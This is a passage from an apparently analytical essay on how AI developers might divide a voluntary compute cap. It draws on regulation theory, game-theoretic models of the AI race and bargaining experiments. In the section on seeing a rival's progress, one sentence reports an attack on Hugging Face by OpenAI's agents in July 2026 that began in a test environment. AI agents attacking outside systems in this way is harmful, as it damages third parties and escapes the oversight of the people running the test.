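Freixas and colleagues show that a planner may do best by offering more generous incentives at first than it would in a single period, because learning about the firm is valuable. In some cases, though, the planner does better with terms so unattractive that an unproductive firm stops producing, even though the planner would want both kinds of firm to produce in a single period. Under a voluntary compute cap, such terms would drive away developers with high restraint costs in order to identify those with low costs. The developers who left could then train without any limit,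 so the method is far less attractive for a cap than for a state-owned factory.

The ratchet effect can also stop developers from swapping allowances. In the example with a known pattern of busy and quiet half-years, suppose A can lend 5 units in a quiet half-year and get them back in the busy one that follows. At a weight of 0.9, the loan is worth −5 + 13.5 = 8.5 to A. But if the regulator concludes from the loan that A didn't need the units and cuts its allowance by 1 unit in every later half-year, A loses 18.5 from the cuts, so it wouldn't lend. At a weight of one half, the loan is worth 2.5 and A loses only 2.3 from the cuts, so it would still lend. More patient developers are more likely to repay loans, but they are also more reluctant to reveal that they have compute to spare.

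The size of this danger depends on how much A's current behaviour reveals about its future restraint costs. If A's restraint cost is low only because its next run isn't ready, a sensible regulator has no reason to cut its later allowance. The danger is greater when the low cost reflects something lasting, such as weak demand for A's models, or when the regulator can't tell whether it is temporary or lasting.

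### Long commitments, renegotiation clauses and tokens

The most direct remedy for the ratchet effect is a promise not to use what developers reveal against them. Freixas and colleagues point out that a planner that can commit never does worse than one that can't, since it could always commit to what it would have done anyway. Laffont and Tirole describe earlier work which found that if a firm's private information never changes, the best long-term scheme is the best one-period scheme repeated. For A, that could mean 6 units in both half-years, whatever the regulator learned in the first.

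Governments find such promises hard to keep. Freixas and colleagues suggest that a planner's successor may not feel bound by them, that detailed long-term plans are expensive to write, and that planners often learn useful information from other sources. All three problems seem severe for AI, where a division based on one year's companies and chips could make little sense two years later. A long commitment also raises the value of winning good terms at the start, so Fearon's model would imply harder bargaining.

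A weaker commitment may be enough. Laffont and Tirole describe research by Baron and Besanko in which the regulator can revise the scheme but must treat the firm fairly, and the firm must stay in the arrangement. Firms with different costs can then reveal those costs in the first period. A rule limiting how far an allowance could fall from one period to the next might have a similar effect. Developers would also have to commit to staying, because a developer that could leave at any time could still take a generous first allowance and then leave.

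Renegotiation clauses let an agreement adapt, but they can weaken the parties' incentives to be honest. *Contract renegotiation in models of asymmetric information* gives the example of an insurer and a firm whose contract deliberately sets employment too low in some circumstances to discourage the firm from lying. Once the firm's choices have revealed the truth, both sides would gain by raising employment. But if the firm expects them to raise it, the threat of low employment no longer keeps the firm honest.

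A clause that let developers reopen the division whenever one of them had an urgent run would have this flaw. A safer clause would reopen talks only after events that everyone can see and no developer can fake, such as a change in the total cap. Even then, Tingley's result implies that a developer expecting to be weaker at the next review will want protection now, perhaps through a guaranteed minimum allowance.

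The budget of claims can be issued as tokens. Each developer receives the same number and spends one whenever it claims an urgent run. If the rules fix the number of tokens in advance, the regulator doesn't need to judge whose claim is true, and a developer that saves a token doesn't lose it for having shown restraint. In another version, the developer making the claim would give its token to the rival that stepped aside. This would work like Athey and Bagwell's future market shares, since a developer that gave way often could claim more often later.

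The token scheme works only if a developer that has spent its tokens is willing to stay in it. Suppose A spends both of its tokens in the first two of four half-years while B saves both of its own. B will then take the whole cap in the last two. If A is busy again in the third half-year and stays in, it loses 15 then and an expected 10 in the fourth, compared with equal splits. It gets new tokens only after that. If the only penalty for refusing is a permanent return to equal splits, A needs a weight of about 0.94 to stay, far above the 1/3 that is enough when the two developers take turns.

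Few developers in a race could be that confident about the future, so a token system would probably need a government or another outside body that could stop A from training after its tokens ran out. Handing out tokens in small batches would limit how much one developer could owe, but it would bring back the errors that come with having few rounds.

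## Models of the AI race: what developers expect without an agreement

Most of the examples so far set each developer's payoff from racing at 0. A real developer's payoff depends on how dangerous the race is, how far ahead or behind the developer is, and how much its rivals can see. Seven models of the AI race published between 2022 and 2026 help to estimate that payoff. They cover whether rivals will hold back and how fast they will go. None divides a cap among developers whose restraint costs are private, so their results can inform a bargain over allowances but do not predict its outcome. Under Nash's solution, for example, a developer with a higher racing payoff or restraint cost gets a larger allowance.

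### How dangerous a race must be before rivals slow down

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to improve their AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Society's ability to keep AI safe also improves, but more slowly than a firm's AI does at full speed. Whenever the leading firm's AI is more capable than society can keep safe, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. In the main version of the model, each firm sees the other's capability. The firms ignore any harm to the rest of society, so the model probably understates the case for restraint.

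Suppose a firm's own progress at full speed adds 2 to its profit growth rate, its rival's progress at full speed subtracts 1, and safety improves at half of full speed. If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1. If both keep pace with safety, their profits grow at 0.5 and there is no danger. Racing therefore adds 0.5 to growth, and both firms prefer it if the hazard, or rate of disaster, is below 0.5.

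If its rival will race regardless, a leader that slows to the safety level halves the growth from its own progress and so loses 1, while the rival's progress hurts it either way. It therefore keeps racing unless the hazard is above 1. When the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so neither firm gains by changing its own plan alone. Above 1, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing in all circumstances is not.

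Fudenberg and Koh prove that, with their profit formula, these three regions exist for any growth rates. If the hazard rises as the firms get further beyond the safety level, they replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable. Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all favour pacing. But if safety is far behind, the leader may race forever even when the pacing plan is an equilibrium.

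In the middle region, the firms might race or pace without a deal, so the disagreement point is uncertain. In one of the paper's examples, the hazard is 0.9 and the leader starts at the safety level, slightly ahead of its rival. If the firms pace, the leader moves only as fast as safety improves, and the follower catches up. By the model's formulas, the leader's expected profit is then 7% higher than in a race (a gain of 0.034 in the model's units), and the follower's is 36% higher (a gain of 0.124).

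If both developers expect to race without a deal and can pay each other, the Nash bargaining solution has the follower pay the leader about 0.045, so that both gain equally. If they can't exchange money, the follower could instead accept a smaller allowance for a while and catch up more slowly. If both expect to pace even without a deal, the leader has no claim to this compensation. A leader that wants a larger allowance therefore has a reason to convince others that it will race.

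When the firms' plans can also depend on earlier events, the threat of a permanent race can support pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat works, up to a limit on the hazard, exactly when each firm prefers pacing to racing, both at the start and at every later level of capability. Their proof allows the two firms to have different profits, so one firm that would rather race is enough to prevent permanent pacing, however much its rival would gain from pacing.

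They also find that firms can sometimes do better by taking turns at risky development than by keeping a steady pace. This works only if, during a firm's own turn, its profits grow faster than impatience and danger reduce their value. The result resembles the allowance swaps described earlier, except that the firms choose their own speeds and have no fixed total to share.

### Why competing labs go so fast

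*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons labs move fast. They compete for a commercial prize, and a lab that slows down alone removes only its own part of a danger they all share. In the main calibration, three identical labs each choose a constant share of their compute for capabilities research and keep 5% for safety. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three labs' payoffs. Otherwise, arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning the prize. The model includes no hidden information about costs.

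Each lab weighs what it loses from one more month of delay against the danger that month removes. If all three labs delay together, they lose only the monthly discount rate of 0.25%, because one of them wins the prize whatever their common speed. A lab that delays alone removes only a third as much danger, so it needs three times the benefit, or 0.75%, to justify the delay. The risk of losing the prize adds 7.5 percentage points to that threshold. The lab therefore keeps speeding up until another month of delay would reduce the total danger by about 8.3%, which is 33 times the level that would justify a common delay.

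| Case in Gan's calibration | Compute for capabilities research | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
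| Two labs race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four labs race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The takeoff period runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that figure. Gan proves only that racing labs go faster than they would under a common rule, provided that delay removes more danger when research is faster and that no lab is already at its maximum speed.

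How much the prize matters depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest for the prize first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule. If each lab first accounts for all the danger from its own research, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap. The average of the two is 65%, but it falls to 44% if a full-speed race has a 25% chance of catastrophe. The prize is probably important, but the 91% figure alone overstates the model's support for that conclusion.

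Safety requirements don't remove the reason to race. In Gan's model, when every lab must spend 25% of its compute on safety, the labs raise their research share from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to 53.6%, but by less than it would if they had kept that share at 50%. One lab's voluntary restraint also achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals only partly match it.

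By Gan's payoff formula, a lab's expected payoff is about 3.3 times as large under the unlimited common rule as under racing, and roughly twice as large under the 12-month limit. These surpluses are large enough to make a deal possible even when labs have quite different restraint costs, but they depend heavily on the assumed 75% risk.

If one lab is a year ahead of two equally advanced rivals, the calibration gives it a 55% chance of winning the prize and each rival about 22%. When the value each lab would have without the prize is included, the leader's payoff from racing is about 59% higher than a rival's, ignoring the small loss from the rivals' later arrival. If a common slowdown kept everyone's odds the same, the leader would also gain most from it, because it would lose most in a catastrophe. Under Nash's solution with payments, the leader would then pay the followers. In the Fudenberg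 and Koh example, the follower paid the leader, but that leader had to give up its lead under the deal, whereas Gan's leader keeps it. A leader that keeps its lead therefore has a weaker case for a larger allowance than its payoff from racing suggests.

### When leader and laggard each prefer to pause

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents the simplest of the seven models. Two identical countries, with the same information and the same view of the risks, choose simultaneously between normal and accelerated development. They are more likely to accelerate if the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks. If the risks are larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation is more stable. Nash's solution would split a cap equally between identical countries, so the model doesn't show how to divide one between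 a leader and a follower.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds that difference to a model of two states, a frontrunner and a laggard. Each chooses once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause for safety, and both know how far apart they are. The paper assumes that a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which would harm both states equally. A pause removes that danger but lowers the state's chance of winning if its rival races. Even if both pause, one of them eventually wins.

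The outcome depends on how bad losing control would be relative to the benefit of winning safely. The table applies the paper's formulas to its case of "informed enemies", in which the loser gets nothing and small differences in capability strongly affect who wins. A cost of 2 means that losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both pause | Both race | Only the frontrunner pauses | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Both pause |
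|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Cost below 1.6 | Never | Cost from 1.6 to 8.9 | Cost above 8.9 |
| 80% | Cost below 2.9 | Cost from 2.9 to 3.1 | Never | Cost above 3.1 |
| 90% | Cost below 1.0 | Cost from 1.0 to 3.7 | Never | Cost above 3.7 |

A state far behind is harder to persuade to pause because racing improves its odds more. In the last row, the laggard has a 10% chance of winning if both pause, which rises to 33% if it races alone. Racing alone would raise the frontrunner's chance only from 90% to 98%. When the two are level, both may want to pause, but each fears being the only one to do so.

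A frontrunner can make a pause more attractive by promising the loser part of the prize. If the loser received 30% of the value of a safe win, a laggard with a 10% chance of winning would pause once the cost reached 2.3 instead of 3.7. Giving the laggard a larger allowance under a compute cap could have the same effect. The laggard's low payoff from racing reduces its share under Nash's bargaining solution, but a pause that almost guarantees its defeat may be worth even less to it than racing, in which case it won't sign without compensation.

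The formulas follow from the assumptions, but the 15% figure is a judgement based on expert surveys. The preprint has not been peer reviewed. Because the states choose only once, neither can respond if the other breaks its word. The paper also argues that governments increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger. Its evidence is mostly open letters, polls, summits and new safety institutes, which don't show how governments would weigh that danger against losing a race.

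### What freed compute does to restraint cost

A developer's restraint cost depends partly on what it can do with the compute it no longer uses for training. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models one lab and a regulator that can see and control how the lab divides its compute. Rivals enter the model only as a deadline. The regulator wants more safety research and must take the compute for it either from customers or from capabilities research.

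The calibration starts with 50% of compute in capabilities research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. Halving the research share extends the takeoff period by only 4.1 months, from 18 to 22.1, because the lab's total compute keeps doubling every six months. If the freed compute goes to customers, their share rises to 70% and the immediate value of the lab's services rises by 25%, since Gan assumes this value grows with the square root of compute. If customers can't use the extra compute, the lab gains nothing from it.

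Strong customer demand makes chips freed from capabilities research more useful now, but it also increases the loss from finishing that research late, so it doesn't always make restraint easier. When the lab finishes the research, all the compute it used becomes available to customers. If they want that compute, every month of delay postpones a large increase in service. Gan finds that a regulator should take extra safety compute from customers if their share after the takeoff period would exceed 63.5%, and partly from capabilities research if it would be lower.

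The 63.5% threshold depends on the calibration, and Gan reports that it rises when the regulator allows a larger loss of services. It also depends on the assumption that research starts with half the compute. When research's share is above 64%, capabilities research is the cheaper source even if customers could use everything it frees. Gan reads one frontier lab's 2026 accounts as showing that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than paying customers.

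A cap might also require developers to spend freed compute on safety research. Suppose developer A's restraint cost is 6 after subtracting 2 units of income from serving customers with its freed chips. Losing that income would raise A's cost to 8, which together with B's cost of 2 would use up the whole 10-unit cap and leave no surplus. The requirement could still be worthwhile because extra safety research lowers a danger that both developers face. In Gan's calibration, moving compute from customers to safety, and doing more of the safety work early, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, while customers lose about two months' worth of average services. Under such a requirement, the developers might need a larger total allowance or some other compensation before they could share the benefit.

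### When seeing a rival's progress helps and when it hurts

Developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, so rivals may be comparing themselves with outdated models. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by letting each firm see the other's capability only when the other deploys a model, after a fixed lag. A firm that has agreed to pace itself can race in secret until then and gain a lasting lead before its rival responds.

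They prove that pacing can't be sustained at any lag if the danger is low, and that it is an equilibrium at every lag if the danger is high enough. In between, pacing can survive only up to a maximum lag. With the growth rates used earlier, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard beyond the safety level, that maximum is 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6 and 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9. Firms facing the higher hazard can therefore tolerate a lag about seven times as long. The model's units don't correspond to months, so the ratio is more informative than either number.

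Outside inspectors who report on internal models could shorten the lag and so reduce what a developer can gain by signing an agreement and then cheating. An allowance that satisfies both developers at the start may fail if one can hide its progress for too long. A developer that is harder to observe may therefore have to accept inspection before rivals agree to its allowance.

The result assumes that hidden models produce neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys them. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 began in a test environment, which suggests that internal models can be dangerous before deployment. If secret racing exposed the firm to danger sooner, it would be less tempting than the calculation implies, but it would also expose the rest of the world.

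Seeing a rival's capabilities can also make a race worse. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) uses proofs and numerical calculations to study two competitors that each start with a certain capability and then decide how much to invest in safety. Investing more in safety lowers a competitor's performance in the race. The paper compares races in which nobody knows any capabilities, each side knows only its own, or both sides know both.

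Competitors that learn they are far apart have less reason to cut corners on safety, because the leader is fairly secure and the laggard is unlikely to win whatever it does. Competitors that learn they are close have more reason to do so, since a small reduction in safety might decide the race. Which effect is stronger depends on how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning.

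In a very decisive race, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. An earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman reached the same result by assuming that the slightest lead guarantees victory. In a less decisive race, public knowledge is often safer because most competitors can see that cutting corners would gain them little. Competitors that know only their own capability keep taking risks in case a rival is close. The draft also finds that the race becomes more dangerous when the loser's safety matters more. This is because losers tend to be developers that have fallen behind and cut more corners, and because each side relies on the other to provide safety.

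Amodei has said that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so publishing their capabilities could reveal a close race. The draft implies that publication without an agreement would raise the risk if developers also believe a small lead would be decisive.

This is compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's result because competitors use information differently in the two models. In the draft, they learn their starting positions and then choose once, with no agreement to protect, whereas in the other model they watch each other's later moves and can punish a breach. A public ranking could therefore do harm even though prompt reporting under a working agreement would help. Roussel and colleagues also conjecture that more uncertainty about relative capability would make a moratorium easier to sustain, but their model doesn't include that uncertainty.

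In his paper on competing labs, Gan shows that if every lab immediately published all its capability findings, the labs would slow to the same speed as under a common rule. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would add to the danger at every lab. Real publication would be slower and less complete, and it would help foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out.

When developers' capabilities are public, it is easier to calculate what each would get by racing, so talks over allowances are less likely to fail, although restraint costs would stay largely hidden. A follower that turns out to be closer to the leader than expected can ask for a larger allowance, while one that is further behind has to accept a smaller one, or may decide that only a reckless race gives it a chance.

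### Why growing compute puts a clock on an agreement

Even an agreement that starts with good monitoring may not last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a leading country and a follower that agree to pause capabilities research. They choose how much monitoring to pay for, and then each can secretly resume research. If monitoring finds the breach in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both race. Otherwise, the breach goes unanswered. The paper shares its technical assumptions with Gan's other two papers, so similar results across the three are not independent confirmation.

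The follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because most of its early progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding compute during the pause, so a follower that started cheating after a year would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that started after two years would need only 5.7. The time available to discover and respond to a breach therefore gets shorter, even though the gap in capability looks the same.

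In the main example, a country gets 2.5 if both comply, 1 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats successfully. Compliance is the better choice only if a cheating country has at least a 32% chance of being caught in time. A shorter window for catching it requires more intensive monitoring to keep that chance at 32%. Each country will pay at most 1.5 for monitoring, because that is what it gains by cooperating instead of racing. At the assumed price, the necessary monitoring costs 1.5 when the window is 6.89 months long. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9.

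| Change to Gan's example | Last month at which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would get 55% of control in a race instead of 50% | 10.8 |
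| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind | Never possible |

The figure of 31.8 months in the second row also depends on the length of the proposed pause, which is 36 months. After month 31.8, too little of the pause remains for a cheating follower to catch up, so the model no longer applies.

Gan proves that cooperation requires that enough monitoring to deter cheating cost no more than either country gains from the deal. He also proves that during a pause, the follower's catch-up time keeps shrinking if its compute grows, and that this eventually ends cooperation unless monitoring gets cheaper or the gains increase. Even when cooperation is possible, racing is also an equilibrium.

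The dates have much weaker support, because Gan chose the countries' payoffs and the price of monitoring for illustration. When he replaces the risk figures in the payoffs with those from his takeoff model, cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before then, a race would be so dangerous that the leader wouldn't start one in response to a breach, so its threat to do so isn't credible. If a full-speed takeoff has a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, cooperation ends at month 0.1.

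The example also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is a decisive victory. In the same calibration, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level of capability first, at month 39.6. If only the final level matters, the follower gains much less by cheating. The clock therefore matters most if a temporary lead is itself valuable, for instance because a country could use it to weaken its rival.

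Applied to companies, the model suggests that close competitors need faster and cheaper monitoring than a clear leader and follower do. Halving the original monitoring cost makes cooperation with the equally equipped follower in the last row possible at the start. For companies of equal capability, the result depends on how large a lead is decisive. In the original example, no agreement is possible if a six-month lead is enough, but cooperation can last until month 12.4 if a 12-month lead is needed.

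How the benefits are divided can also change how long cooperation lasts. In the main example, the follower's window shrinks while the leader's stays at 12 months by assumption, so cheating becomes worthwhile for the follower first. If the leader gives up 0.2 of its payoff from cooperation, and the follower receives it only while it complies, cooperation lasts until about month 26 by Gan's formulas. The leader could make this transfer through allowances that shift gradually towards the follower as its ability to catch up grows. The leader can't give away much more, because beyond a transfer of about 0.24 it would do better by cheating than by paying for enough monitoring to keep the deal.

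## Laboratory experiments on bargaining with unequal costs and hidden information

The theory so far assumes that developers calculate their gains correctly and care only about their own gains. Economists have tested both assumptions by paying people, mostly students, to bargain over small sums under controlled rules. A player who gains less than the other side from each unit, or who alone knows how much a deal is worth, represents a developer with an unusual or hidden restraint cost.

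### Knowing what the other side stands to win

In 1979 Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf designed a bargaining game that removes the effect of differences in people's attitudes to risk. Two players divide a set of lottery tickets. A player with 70% of the tickets has a 70% chance of winning their own cash prize, and the two prizes can differ in size. If time runs out before they agree, both get nothing. Nash's solution gives each player half the tickets, regardless of the size of the prizes or who knows them.

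Players split the tickets about equally when each knew only their own prize, or when both knew the prizes were equal. When both knew the prizes differed, some pairs still split the tickets equally, but others divided them so that both players had the same expected winnings.

Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, tested whose knowledge of the prizes affected bargaining over lottery tickets. One player could win $20 and the other $5. Splitting the tickets equally would give them expected winnings of $10 and $2.50. For both to expect $4, the $20 player would have to accept only 20% of the tickets. All players knew their own prize. The experimenters varied who also knew their opponent's prize, and whether players knew how much their opponent had been told.

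Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, reports that agreements near the 20–80 division became common only if the $5 player knew both prizes. The $20 player's knowledge had little effect on the terms. The lecture slides *Nash Bargaining* give the share of pairs that failed to agree:

| Who knew both prizes | Failures when players knew what the other had been told | Failures when they didn't |
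|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

Talks failed most often when the $5 player knew both prizes, the $20 player didn't, and the $5 player was unsure whether the $20 player did. A $20 player might honestly doubt that the other prize was only $5, but the $5 player couldn't tell this doubt from a bargaining tactic. A regulator that reveals information about developers' costs should therefore probably do so publicly, so that each developer knows what the others know.

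When players were unsure what their opponent had been told, players with the $5 prize who knew both prizes got better terms than those who didn't, but more of their negotiations failed, so they didn't earn more on average. Roth concludes that they weren't simply being unrealistic, since no other behaviour seen in the experiment would have earned them more.

These results cast doubt on one of the earlier predictions. When a unit of compute was worth 2 to developer A and 1 to developer B, Nash's solution gave A 5.5 units and B 4.5, and A gained twice as much as B. A developer in B's position that behaved like the $5 players might insist on equal gains, which would leave A with 4.67 units and B with 5.33. Claiming that a forgone training run was extremely valuable supports a developer's demand for compensation, but it is therefore also risky. It suggests that the developer gains a lot from each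 unit of its allowance, which rivals can use to argue for a larger share for themselves.

### What people accept as a fair share

Roth at first expected that knowing the prizes affected bargaining because better-informed players have more strategic options. Roth, Malouf and Murnighan tested this in 1981 by describing the prizes as amounts of an artificial commodity instead of money. This left the strategic position unchanged, but knowing the other player's prize no longer had the same effect. Players seemed to expect the other side to take a demand for equal money seriously, but not a demand for equal amounts of an unfamiliar commodity. Developers could similarly disagree about whether fairness means equal chips, equal cuts or equal profits.

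Past experience also affects which demands people take seriously. Roth and Françoise Schoumaker had people with prizes of $40 and $10 play 25 games each. In the first 15, many unknowingly played against a computer, which accustomed some $40 players to receiving about 20% of the lottery tickets and others to receiving about half. The $10 players had matching experiences. In the last ten games, the participants played each other and could see how their opponent had recently bargained. According to Roth, the results supported the idea that information about prizes affects bargaining by changing what bargainers expect the other side to find credible. The first division of a compute cap could similarly affect which demands developers take seriously in later talks, even if everyone called it temporary.

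A fairness standard can also influence people who don't share it. In *A simple experimental test of the Coase conjecture* (Fanning and Kloosterman, 2017), one player proposed divisions of chips, round after round, until the other accepted. In one version, the chips were worth three times as much to the proposer, so equal payoffs meant giving the responder three quarters of them. The paper's theory predicts almost immediate agreement on equal payoffs if the players lose little by waiting and the proposer doesn't know how much the responder cares about fairness. A selfish responder can then hold out just as a fair-minded one would. The players' behaviour strongly supported the theory. A developer that gets little value from each unit of compute might also win a large allowance by holding out, if its rivals believe it may care about equal gains.

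People judge an unfair offer less harshly if the person making it couldn't have known it was unfair. In *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, sellers with high costs were more likely to accept a poor offer when the buyer didn't know their costs. Fully disclosing restraint costs could therefore make some developers harder to satisfy, because they would see a small allowance as deliberately unfair.

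### When only one side knows how much there is to share

Some talks fail even when both sides have full information. Sopher (1990), in *Bargaining and the Joint-Cost Theory of Strikes*, had fully informed pairs bargain over a sum that shrank with each period of delay. Disagreements, which economists in this field call strikes, were frequent and didn't disappear with practice. So when some pairs fail to agree in an experiment with hidden information, that alone doesn't show that the hidden information was the cause.

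*An Experimental Analysis of Strikes in Bargaining Games with One-Sided Private Information* (Forsythe, Kennan and Sopher, 1991) compared games in which theory gives a good reason for strikes with games in which it doesn't. Two players divided a sum of money that could be one of two sizes. One player knew the size, while the other knew only the odds of each size.

Suppose the pie is equally likely to be $2 or $6. An uninformed player who always wants a deal can't demand more than $2. If that player could make a final demand of $6, it would succeed half the time and earn $3 on average, so the risk of a strike would be worth taking. If the two sizes were $4 and $6, the safe demand would earn up to $4 and the risky one would still average $3. A rule is efficient here if no other truthful rule would make the uninformed player, or the informed player with either pie, better off without making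 one of them worse off. According to the theory, an efficient rule can include strikes over the small pie only if the large pie times its probability is more than the small pie.

Forsythe and colleagues found this test very helpful in explaining when strikes occurred. Their subjects differed considerably in generosity and attitudes to risk, so no player could be sure of an opponent's motives, but the main conclusions still seemed robust.

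Camerer, Nave and Smith (2019), in *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information*, extended the design to six equally likely pie sizes, from $1 to $6. They recruited 110 students at two Californian universities to play 120 rounds each, with a new random partner every round. Only the informed player saw the size of the pie. The two players had ten seconds to agree on the uninformed player's payment by moving markers on a screen, and both got nothing if they failed. The experimenters paid players for a random 15% of the rounds, plus $5 for attending. Uninformed players typically earned about $18 from bargaining and informed players about $25.

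As in the earlier two-cost example, a rule can deter bluffing by making it riskier, here by making talks over small pies fail more often. With a $4 pie, an honest player who always gets a deal pays $2 and keeps $2. Claiming that the pie is $3 would let the player keep $2.50, but if talks over $3 pies succeed only 80% of the time, the lie also earns $2 on average.

Camerer and colleagues used this reasoning to make two sets of predictions. In one, players put efficiency first, so they always agree on pies of $4 or more, but the uninformed player never gets more than $2. In the other, players split the pie equally whenever they agree, but they fail to agree more often.

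| Pie | Pairs that agreed | Prediction if efficiency comes first | Prediction if equality comes first | Uninformed player's average payment in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 42% | 40% | 29% | $0.63 |
| $2 | 48% | 60% | 43% | $1.05 |
| $3 | 54% | 80% | 57% | $1.44 |
| $4 | 69% | 100% | 71% | $1.77 |
| $5 | 73% | 100% | 86% | $1.93 |
| $6 | 81% | 100% | 100% | $2.13 |
| Average | 61% | 80% | 64% | $1.49 |

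As the theory predicts, larger pies led to more deals. But failed talks cost the players 32% of all the money available, compared with 10% under the efficient prediction and 24% under the equal one. Even at $6, where both predictions are zero failures, 19% of pairs got nothing. The failure rate was similar, at 10–20%, in the lottery-ticket games, which in theory should also have had none. Ordinary disputes and the ten-second limit probably explain much of the gap.

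Equal splits were the most common outcome for pies of up to $4. For larger pies, 31% of deals gave the uninformed player $2 and 19% were equal splits. Informed players therefore benefited from their private information mainly when the pie was large. They kept $3.87 of a $6 pie on average, but only 37 cents of a $1 pie, perhaps because their partners didn't believe the pie was so small. Under a compute cap, a developer with a low restraint cost is like the informed player with a $6 pie, and its bluffing may create distrust that hurts developers that really can concede little.

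The pairs could have avoided these failures despite the hidden information, because there was always something to share, unlike in Myerson and Satterthwaite's problem. If every pair had agreed to pay the uninformed player $1 a round, the informed player would have averaged $2.50. In the experiment, uninformed players averaged about $0.98 and informed players about $1.39, counting failed rounds as zero. Under a flat payment, however, an informed player with a $1 pie would keep nothing, and an uninformed player hoping for half of $6 may not want to settle for $1 in advance. The comparison still supports the earlier finding that a crude fixed division can do better than haggling over hidden costs.

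Camerer, Chen and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment at National Taiwan University with small changes in *Using Machine Learning to Understand Bargaining Experiments*. Between 62% and 66% of pairs agreed, depending on the version. The agreement rate was 65% when the stakes were five times higher and 66% when participants had already played a full session. Each of these two figures comes from a single session, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. But neither suggests that more money or practice would bring people close to the efficient prediction.

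In both countries, a computer model could predict with only modest accuracy which talks would fail, based on how players moved their markers. Talks were more likely to fail when the two positions were far apart or the informed player's current offer was low. In California, each extra dollar in the uninformed player's opening demand was associated with a fall of about five percentage points in the chance of a deal. A mediator in talks over compute could watch for similar signs.

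### Conversation, formal reports and earlier deals

Experiments with hidden information on both sides are closer to bargaining over a compute cap, because each developer has its own secrets. Camerer and colleagues report in their review that people who can talk face to face or exchange messages usually reach more deals than theory predicts. When each side can make only one offer, failures are more common and the theory's main predictions hold up well. One likely reason is that people in conversation reveal more than is in their interest. Corporate negotiators with lawyers present may be more careful, so the one-offer results could be the safer guide.

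Formal rules don't guarantee honest reports, even when honesty is in people's interest. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* reports that people kept misstating their values in sealed bids when this harmed both them and the pair. It attributes this to a possible built-in bias towards strategic misreporting. Under the uniform rule, a developer gains nothing by exaggerating its plans, but developers might still do so if they assumed that every regulator's form rewards exaggeration. Practice rounds and a worked example might help, but persistent misreporting is a reason to favour rules that need few reports.

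Seeing how other negotiations ended can also prevent some failures. In *Learning from Strike*, players made take-it-or-leave-it offers without knowing how much there was to share. Strikes became less common when players could see the results of earlier bargains, because they adjusted their demands. But they couldn't see how the parties had reached those results, and when people cared about fairness, the results alone weren't enough to guarantee better bargains for both sides. Publishing past trades in allowances would probably help developers in the same limited way.

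### Negotiation by software

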